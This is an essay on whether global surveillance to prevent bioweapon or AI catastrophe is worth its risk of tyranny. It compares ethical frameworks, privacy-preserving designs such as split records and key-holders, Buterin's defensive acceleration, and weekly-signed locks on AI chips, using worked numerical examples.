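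In *Into the darkness?*, the political philosopher Bertram (2026) fears that humanity will survive AI only to live under endless tyranny. To resist, people must find one another, argue and plan, and AI could analyze those conversations as they took place. Even someone who quietly hid fugitives in a basement, as people did in Nazi Germany, would change the building's electronic readings enough to attract the police. Bertram presents this as a fear rather than a forecast, and hopes it is unfounded. But if he is right, people under surveillance would already have lost the means to end an abuse by the time it began.

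The republican argument can also favor surveillance, because someone who can kill everyone with a homemade virus has unchecked power over them too. Smith (2020), in *A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance*, accepts that surveillance can be a serious source of domination but argues that it can also serve legitimate republican purposes, so private attempts to block it with technology may be wrong. He would make it accountable through legal liability, which would give technology companies a reason to side with civil society groups in defending people's privacy. But *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that the power to watch has outgrown the traditional republican safeguards, and suggests either creating a new institution to counter that power or greatly strengthening privacy. For a republican, then, the regime is acceptable only if the people it watches can control it,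 and nobody has shown that they could on a world scale.

People who believe in rights have a similar concern. Knutsson cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override it. That right supports stopping the man with the virus, but it also counts against building the regime, which would expose everyone to a risk of tyranny. The officials who build it would have to justify that risk to each person, including the billions whom nobody suspects of anything.

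*Contractualists* ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, and they compare people's complaints one by one without adding them up. Suppose tyranny would mean a dull but bearable life for 90 percent of people (k = −0.5) and torture for the other 10 percent (k = 3). The regime's value is 0.03 − 0.03k, so it is worth +0.045 to each member of the majority and −0.06 to each member of the minority, for an average of about +0.035. A utilitarian could accept the regime because the average is positive, but a contractualist would say that the minority can reasonably refuse to bear such a risk for everybody else's sake. The majority can complain too, however, since they are more likely to die without the regime. Contractualists might accept the regime if its founders could give the minority special protection, such as a veto over how officials used the cameras.

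Consent would answer many of these objections, but the Panopticon could hardly depend on it. A person who agrees to wear a camera can't consent for everyone else it records. The authorities couldn't let anyone refuse, since plotters would refuse too. Children and future generations can't consent. A democratic vote would give the regime more legitimacy, but a majority can vote to endanger a minority, and a vote taken in 2030 doesn't show what people born in 2100 would accept.

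An emergency is a better justification, at least for a while. If the police knew that someone in a certain city was about to release a deadly virus, few defenders of privacy would object to a search of every garage there, since objecting would put a few hours of privacy above billions of lives. Most believers in rights can therefore say that an emergency overrides the right if the search is necessary, no gentler method would work, and the search ends when the danger does. The surveillance regime would have trouble meeting the last condition, because its emergency might last for centuries. A power that lasts that long needs the kind of justification people expect from a constitution.

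### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Many people find several of these views partly convincing. They could look for a measure that does tolerably well on most of the views, even if it isn't the best on any. The table compares the surveillance regime with two alternatives. The research ban from the earlier example cuts extinction risk from 10 to 6 percent and raises tyranny risk from 2 to 2.5 percent. An invented program to prevent great wars cuts extinction risk from 10 to 9 percent and tyranny risk from 2 to 1.5 percent. The table's values are in percentage points, each worth the same as removing one point of extinction risk.

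| Way of judging | Surveillance regime | Research ban | War prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny is as bad as extinction (k = 0) | +3 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Tyranny is much worse than extinction (k = 3) | −6 | +2 | +3 |
| Only present people count, and life under tyranny is half as good | +4.5 | +3.75 | +1.25 |
| The same, but being watched makes life 1 percent worse | −1.7 | +3.75 | +1.25 |
| Only suffering counts, and most of it is in the tyranny | Worse | Worse, but by a sixth as much | Better |
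| Freedom from domination | Wrong even without abuse, unless the people control it | Depends on how officials enforce it | No objection |

War prevention removes the least extinction risk, but it is acceptable in every row of the table. The research ban gives more protection and is unacceptable only if suffering is all that matters, though officials would have to enforce it without watching everyone. The surveillance regime is best only for someone who counts only present people and thinks they wouldn't mind being watched. No measure that helps humanity survive can satisfy everyone, because a negative utilitarian would reject all three if they thought a good future would contain more suffering than a tyranny.

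The results also depend on how dangerous the world is. If extinction were nearly certain without surveillance, and neither of the gentler measures could stop it, choosing war prevention would mean accepting near-certain extinction to avoid violating anyone's moral principles.

Another method is to average the views, weighting each by one's confidence in it. The view with the largest numbers can then determine the result, even if it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose a woman is 99 percent sure that k is 0, but gives a 1 percent chance to a view on which k is a million. Her average k is 10,000. She would have to reject the regime, and any other that didn't remove more than 10,000 points of extinction risk for each point of tyranny risk it added.

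A different extreme view could push her the other way. If she were 99.9 percent sure that only the 8.2 billion people now alive mattered and gave total utilitarianism a 0.1 percent chance, with 10²³ future lives at stake and a k near 0, that view alone would add

0.001 × 0.03 × 10²³ = 3 × 10¹⁸ lives

in the regime's favor. Nothing that happened to 8.2 billion people could outweigh that.

MacAskill and Assadi describe how an average across moral views, weighted by their probabilities, can grow without limit. Someone might give a small probability to the view that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses. They would then have reason to consider views on which it is a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion times. Given how little anybody knows about the subject, it would be strange to be a hundred times less confident in each step than in the one before,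 so the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

One way to prevent this is to put every view on the same scale, so that the distance between its best and worst outcomes is always 1. Suppose someone gives 60 percent to the view that tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, and 40 percent to the view that only suffering matters and nearly all of it is in the tyranny. On the common scale, the regime is worth +0.03 on one view and −0.03 on the other, and the average is

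0.6 × 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.03 = +0.006.

With the weights reversed, it would be −0.006, so the verdict follows the more probable view. But this method has a drawback too, because it gives a view on which very little is at stake as much influence as one on which almost everything is. MacAskill and Assadi list several other ways to set the scale and report that philosophers haven't agreed on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything.

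## Designs meant to protect without enabling tyranny

The surveillance regime in the earlier examples adds 3 percentage points of tyranny risk, but that figure would depend on the regime's design. If engineers and lawmakers could cut it to half a point, someone with k = 3 would count the regime as a gain of 4 points instead of a loss of 6.

Several writers have proposed designs with this aim. For each one, we need to know which attacks it would stop, who could misuse it, and what would happen if the government itself were the abuser. A safeguard that stops a corrupt police officer may do nothing to stop a government from abusing the system.

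### Searching records without reading them

A bomb-sniffing dog tells its handler whether a bag is dangerous and nothing else about its contents. But an officer who checks security camera footage to see whether a suspect was on a station platform also sees everyone else who was there. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this the bundling problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They use *structured transparency* to mean enforcing agreed rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system this way, so that it would run only with the permission of several independent parties.

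Suppose a government wants to find people who may be making a virus without a license. Companies that sell DNA and laboratory supplies record a 1 for each customer who buys something on a warning list. They split each record among three computers, one run by a court, one by a university and one by a health agency. To split a 1, a seller picks two random digits, say 7 and 5, and then a third that makes the total end in 1. Here the third digit is 9, because 7 + 5 + 9 = 21. Each computer gets one digit, and no one can work out the record from that digit alone.

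A different supplier splits another 1 for the same customer into 4, 8 and 9. Each computer adds the two digits it holds, giving 11, 13 and 18. These add up to 42, and the last digit shows that the customer has two warning signs, although no computer ever held either record. With some more steps, the computers can check whether a total passes a threshold without revealing the total.

The government may run only one approved query, which looks for unlicensed customers with at least three warning signs. Usually it finds nobody. If it finds someone, the name stays locked until three of five independent key-holders agree to release it. The police then see that person's purchases and nobody else's.

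Trask and colleagues divide such a system into five parts. *Input privacy* keeps the records hidden from the people who process them. *Output privacy* stops anyone from working out more than they should from the answers, here by limiting how many queries officials can run. *Input verification* shows that the records came from the sellers. *Output verification* lets an auditor confirm that the computers ran the approved query, without seeing the data. The rule about the five key-holders is an example of *flow governance*, which determines who can change or release what.

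This system could catch someone who bought a virus's ingredients from ordinary sellers, but not someone who stole them or made the easy bomb from household materials. Encryption doesn't make the query more accurate. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier for the Panopticon, the key-holders would still have to consider 820,000 innocent people each year, though everyone else's records would stay closed. Adding up purchases is far easier than analyzing encrypted video from billions of cameras. In 2020, Trask and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use.

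### Who holds the keys

A thief or a nosy clerk would learn very little from such a system. But a government could order the key-holders to release names, replace the key-holders, or approve a new query to find people who bought banned books. It could also ignore the system and seize the sellers' own records.

If each of the five key-holders has an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request, the chance that at least three agree is about 0.9 percent. Requiring all five to agree would reduce this to 0.001 percent, but it would also make the system much worse at stopping attacks. If each key-holder had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a genuine request, the three-vote rule would block about 0.9 percent of genuine requests and the unanimity rule about 41 percent.

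The protection also depends on the key-holders' independence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a ruler can threaten all of them at once. The chance that an improper request succeeds is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 5.8 percent

under the three-vote rule, and 5.0 percent under unanimity. Adding more key-holders hardly helps against a ruler who can jail them all. Foreign key-holders would help against a national government, which can't easily arrest a judge in another country, but a world authority would have no foreign judges to fear.

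Trask and colleagues recognize that their tools are "morally agnostic". Someone could use perfectly encrypted data to learn how to manipulate people, so whenever a flow of information is called ideal, one must ask, "ideal for whom?" They also warn that some privacy technologies could reduce accountability. Snowden could expose the NSA because he had access to its documents. If the staff of a future agency saw only random digits, few would know enough to expose anything.

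Bostrom's proposal to show each anonymized clip to 100 random citizens would make it harder to threaten the people who decide, since nobody would know in advance who they were. It would also take little of each citizen's time. If the software flagged 8.2 million clips a year, one for every thousand people, each person would watch a clip about once every ten years.

But Bostrom's rule that ten votes out of 100 are enough to send a clip to the authorities would give intolerant minorities a lot of power. If a fifth of citizens would vote to investigate anyone they saw at an unpopular religious service, 99.8 percent of such clips would get at least ten votes. One remedy would be to also ask the 100 citizens whether the suspected act would be wrong, and to send the clip only if nearly all of them said it would. Even then, a government that ran the software could leave out clips of its own officers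 or ignore the vote.

### Whether people would trust the limits

Ben Garfinkel, one of Trask's co-authors, has made a broader case for optimism about privacy. Before industrialization, families commonly slept in one room, and people with an embarrassing question had to ask someone they knew. Separate bedrooms, cars and search engines have given people much more privacy from relatives and neighbors, while governments and companies have learned far more about them.

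Garfinkel blames much of this loss on bundling, in which an institution that needs one fact usually has to collect many. If AI did the checking and encryption hid the data from the people running the AI, institutions might no longer need to see anyone's records. In his example, Estonian researchers used education and tax records to find out whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate, and neither of the agencies that held the records had to reveal its files.

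His optimism is conditional because these methods are still too slow and difficult for most purposes. They would also remove a government's excuse for collecting too much information, but they wouldn't stop it from wanting to. The Stasi, for example, wanted to know who its critics were, so it would have had no use for a system that hid them.

Ordinary people would have trouble checking the limits too. An auditor may be able to prove that three computers ran the approved query, but someone wearing a camera can't tell whether it sends a second copy of the footage somewhere else. Trask and colleagues say the problem of copying "can never truly be solved". Richards points out in *The Dangers of Surveillance* that nobody can challenge a secret government program until someone discovers it.

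If officials published their queries, the public could check them, but plotters could learn how to avoid them. Officials could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each query immediately and its full text a year later, so that anyone could confirm that the text had not been changed. This would eventually expose an abuse, though perhaps too late for its victims.

Bostrom himself expects that people might become guarded and conventional if they think everything they say is "on the record." Their behavior would depend on what they believed about the cameras, so a system run honestly but trusted by nobody could silence people as effectively as one run dishonestly. The writer Maciej Cegłowski uses the term "ambient privacy" for the idea that leaving everyday life unrecorded has value. He writes that "not every conversation needs to be a deposition" in an essay quoted in *Maciej Cegłowski on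 Privacy in the Information Age* (Schneier, 2019).

These predictions are plausible, but they don't measure how much people would censor themselves under a carefully limited system. The concern is strongest for cameras that record conversations and much weaker for searches of DNA orders, because hardly anyone orders genes as part of their private life.

### Letting everyone watch everyone

The science-fiction writer David Brin would let citizens see as much as officials do. He thought surveillance cameras were coming anyway and that the important question was who would control them. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagined two cities with cameras all over their streets, one where only the police can see the pictures and another where anyone can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters.

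A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics says that people in such a world should expect to record police officers whenever they are on duty, keep recordings of their own lives so that nobody can distort what happened, and push governments to give up their secrets. An article on Gizmodo argues that universal recording would also let society reduce police powers. Officers may now search and detain people on suspicion because they need to investigate, but if everything were on film, they would usually have the evidence already. A victim too frightened to report an abuser could wait until she was safe and then use the recording.

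Recordings can restrain officials. In 2020, a teenager filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd. Her video contradicted the police department's first account and helped convict the officer. But it had this effect because journalists could publish it and a court was willing to act on it. Under a ruler who controlled the courts, everyone might watch an unjust arrest and be unable to do anything about it.

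Practical Ethics argues that if people watched everyone and every gram of uranium, governments could publish the plans for the atomic bomb, because nobody could build one in secret. This might work for a weapon that needs a rare metal. But if the weapon were a virus that anyone could grow in three weeks, millions of people would learn the method from public cameras in laboratories, and any gap in coverage could be fatal.

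Neighbors can be oppressive too, as in Scott Alexander's society of compulsory electric shocks, and open cameras would help them enforce their rules.

### Protection that watches almost nobody

Controls on a few inputs, such as synthetic DNA, need far less information about people than mass surveillance does. The United States already makes laboratories vet employees who handle dangerous germs, and this kind of control became more important after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Bostrom points out that a bad actor can look for a country with looser rules. He adds that officials still focus on germ samples, although the greater danger increasingly comes from information and technology. A tyrant who took over these controls could keep rivals from making vaccines, but records on virologists wouldn't help him find many dissidents.

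People can also defend themselves against a germ without knowing who released it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made defense part of a general strategy in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025) restated the strategy in *d/acc*, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The strategy is to speed up technologies that are better for protecting people than for harming them and that don't give more power to a central authority.

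Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Buildings already have good ventilation and air filters. Within a day of learning the virus's genetic sequence, people can update pocket air testers to detect it. Hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. If 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, the outbreak dies out in two months.

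Some invented numbers show how this could work. Let each infected person infect three others if nobody takes precautions. Suppose filters halve the spread, and 60 percent of people follow rules that reduce their own transmission by 70 percent. Each case then leads to

3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87 new cases.

With the filters, new cases would fall from 10,000 per round to about 2,500 after ten rounds of infection. Without them, each case would lead to 1.74 others, and there would be about 2.5 million new cases in the tenth round. If the virus were as contagious as measles, with each person infecting 15 others, the filters would have to block about 89 percent of the spread instead of half.

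The same filters and masks work whether a germ came from nature, a terrorist or the government. Buterin's main objection to the freedom tag is that the central authority is often itself the source of risk, and he mentions that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic. The origin of Covid is disputed, but the Soviet anthrax leak of 1979 shows that a state's work on germs can endanger its own people.

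Officials could misuse some of the equipment. Carbon dioxide sensors can reveal when a room is occupied. Similarly, according to Trask and colleagues, detailed electricity meter data can show when people are home and even which television channel they are watching. Buterin would use encryption and added noise to protect data from the air sensors. A tyrant could also withhold vaccines, though that would be harder if any hospital could make them.

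Defenses of this kind would do nothing against the easy bomb. They might also fail against a germ that spread silently for years or came in many varieties at once. Bostrom supports better air filters and disease monitoring, but considers them only partial protection.

These designs also need funding. Buterin concedes that avoiding central control makes it harder to earn money from an invention. Owocki, who supports the approach, says in *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026) that it has a funding problem. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (2025), wants a more specific strategy for biological defense. Governments could buy filters and fund vaccines without gaining much power over anyone, so public funding need not defeat the designs' purpose.

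### Three signatures a week

Buterin found the strongest criticism of his first essay to be that these defenses might come too late. If superintelligent AI were only about six years away, people would also have to slow down its development. He suggests starting with legal liability for harm. Owners would also be liable if an AI hijacked their equipment, which would give laboratories and companies a reason to secure their computers. He acknowledges that lawsuits do little to restrain armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

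If liability weren't enough, Buterin would add a "soft pause". Manufacturers would build a lock into industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones. Each week the chips would stop unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, had all signed a message allowing them to continue. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies couldn't approve one company's chips and stop another's. He wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

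This combines an expiry date with divided authority. It would protect against a government that wanted to exempt its own army, unless that government could make chips without the lock. The signers would learn nothing about anyone's private life, but one of them could threaten to withhold its signature to get its way on something else. They could also stop the chips by accident. If each body signed on time in 99.9 percent of weeks, the chance of getting through a year without a missed signature would be

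0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 86 percent.

Buterin also regards the lock as temporary, because he expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do about five years earlier.

An expiry date is less useful for surveillance than for chips. If a disagreement stops the signatures, the dangerous chips stop too, which leaves people safer. But when a surveillance law expires, monitoring ends while plotters can carry on. Suppose legislators must renew the law every five years and do so 95 percent of the time. The chance that it survives all 20 renewals in a century is only 36 percent, which is too low if the world needs continuous protection. If legislators think a lapse would be fatal, they may renew the law every time without examining it, so the expiry date wouldn't limit abuse.

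Expiry dates work better for the recordings. If plotters need three weeks to grow a virus, the police might need only 30 days of video and could delete anything older. A new ruler would then inherit the cameras but not twenty years of his opponents' conversations. He could still start recording, and nobody could be sure that earlier officials hadn't kept copies.

### Building the system before the danger appears

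Bostrom wants surveillance built in advance mainly because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He also doubts that governments would act quickly even if they could see the danger coming. The superpowers faced the threat of nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, yet governments achieved only limited disarmament. An international agreement takes years to negotiate, and by the time the last reluctant country agrees to join, another may have changed its mind.

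People who would abuse a surveillance system could take control of it even if it were left mostly unused. Bostrom replies that starting to build one carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

Whether this would lower the risk of tyranny depends on how long the system sits ready. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance this century of a discovery that frightens governments into total surveillance. Let a system built in panic have a 40 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and a careful one a 10 percent chance once officials switch it on. Having the careful system ready saves

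0.10 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 3 percentage points

of tyranny risk. But if twenty leaders control the idle system over the century, the chance that at least one of them uses it for tyranny must stay below 3 percent, so each leader's chance must be below about 0.15 percent. The earlier example of turnkey totalitarianism used 2 percent, which adds up to 33 percent over the century.

The idle system might also prevent extinction. Suppose half of these discoveries would kill everyone unless surveillance was ready, and the other half would lead to the panicked version. The idle system would then remove 5 points of extinction risk and 1 point of tyranny risk. For someone who thinks tyranny is just as bad as extinction, it would be worth building if each leader's chance of misusing it was below about 0.3 percent. The chance would have to be lower for someone who thinks tyranny is worse.

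Bostrom's argument also requires the safeguards to survive a panic. A frightened government with cameras already in place could simply remove the limits on their use. Bostrom notes that someone could subvert a well-meant project while building it, that serious flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and that even a system that worked perfectly could inspire others to build versions without its democratic safeguards.

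But governments could keep other things ready besides cameras, and some would be much less useful to a tyrant.

| What governments keep ready | What it offers after a dangerous discovery | What a later tyrant would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras everywhere, switched off | Immediate surveillance of everyone | Most of what he needs to find and arrest opponents |
| Cameras in warehouses, with trained staff | Surveillance after several months | The same, but opponents would see it coming |
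| Encrypted records of laboratory purchases | A way to find recent buyers of the ingredients | A search system he could extend to other purchases |
| Locks on AI chips or DNA-making machines | A halt to most work on those machines within a week | Power to shut down research and industry |
| Filters, masks and vaccine plants | Protection against many germs | Medical supplies he could withhold |

Storing the cameras in warehouses would give the public a warning before surveillance began, but would also delay the protection. If installation took six months, people would have that long to stop a ruler who started it without a good reason, but a plotter who needed three weeks to grow a virus could finish before the cameras were working.

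Filters and vaccine plants don't involve this trade-off, because they would be of very little use to a tyrant even if they were built a century early. They also take years to build, so Bostrom's point about timing is a strong reason to start now. His point would justify installing cameras in advance only if filters, vaccines and locked machines couldn't stop the likely weapon, and if people could trust twenty leaders in a row not to misuse the cameras.
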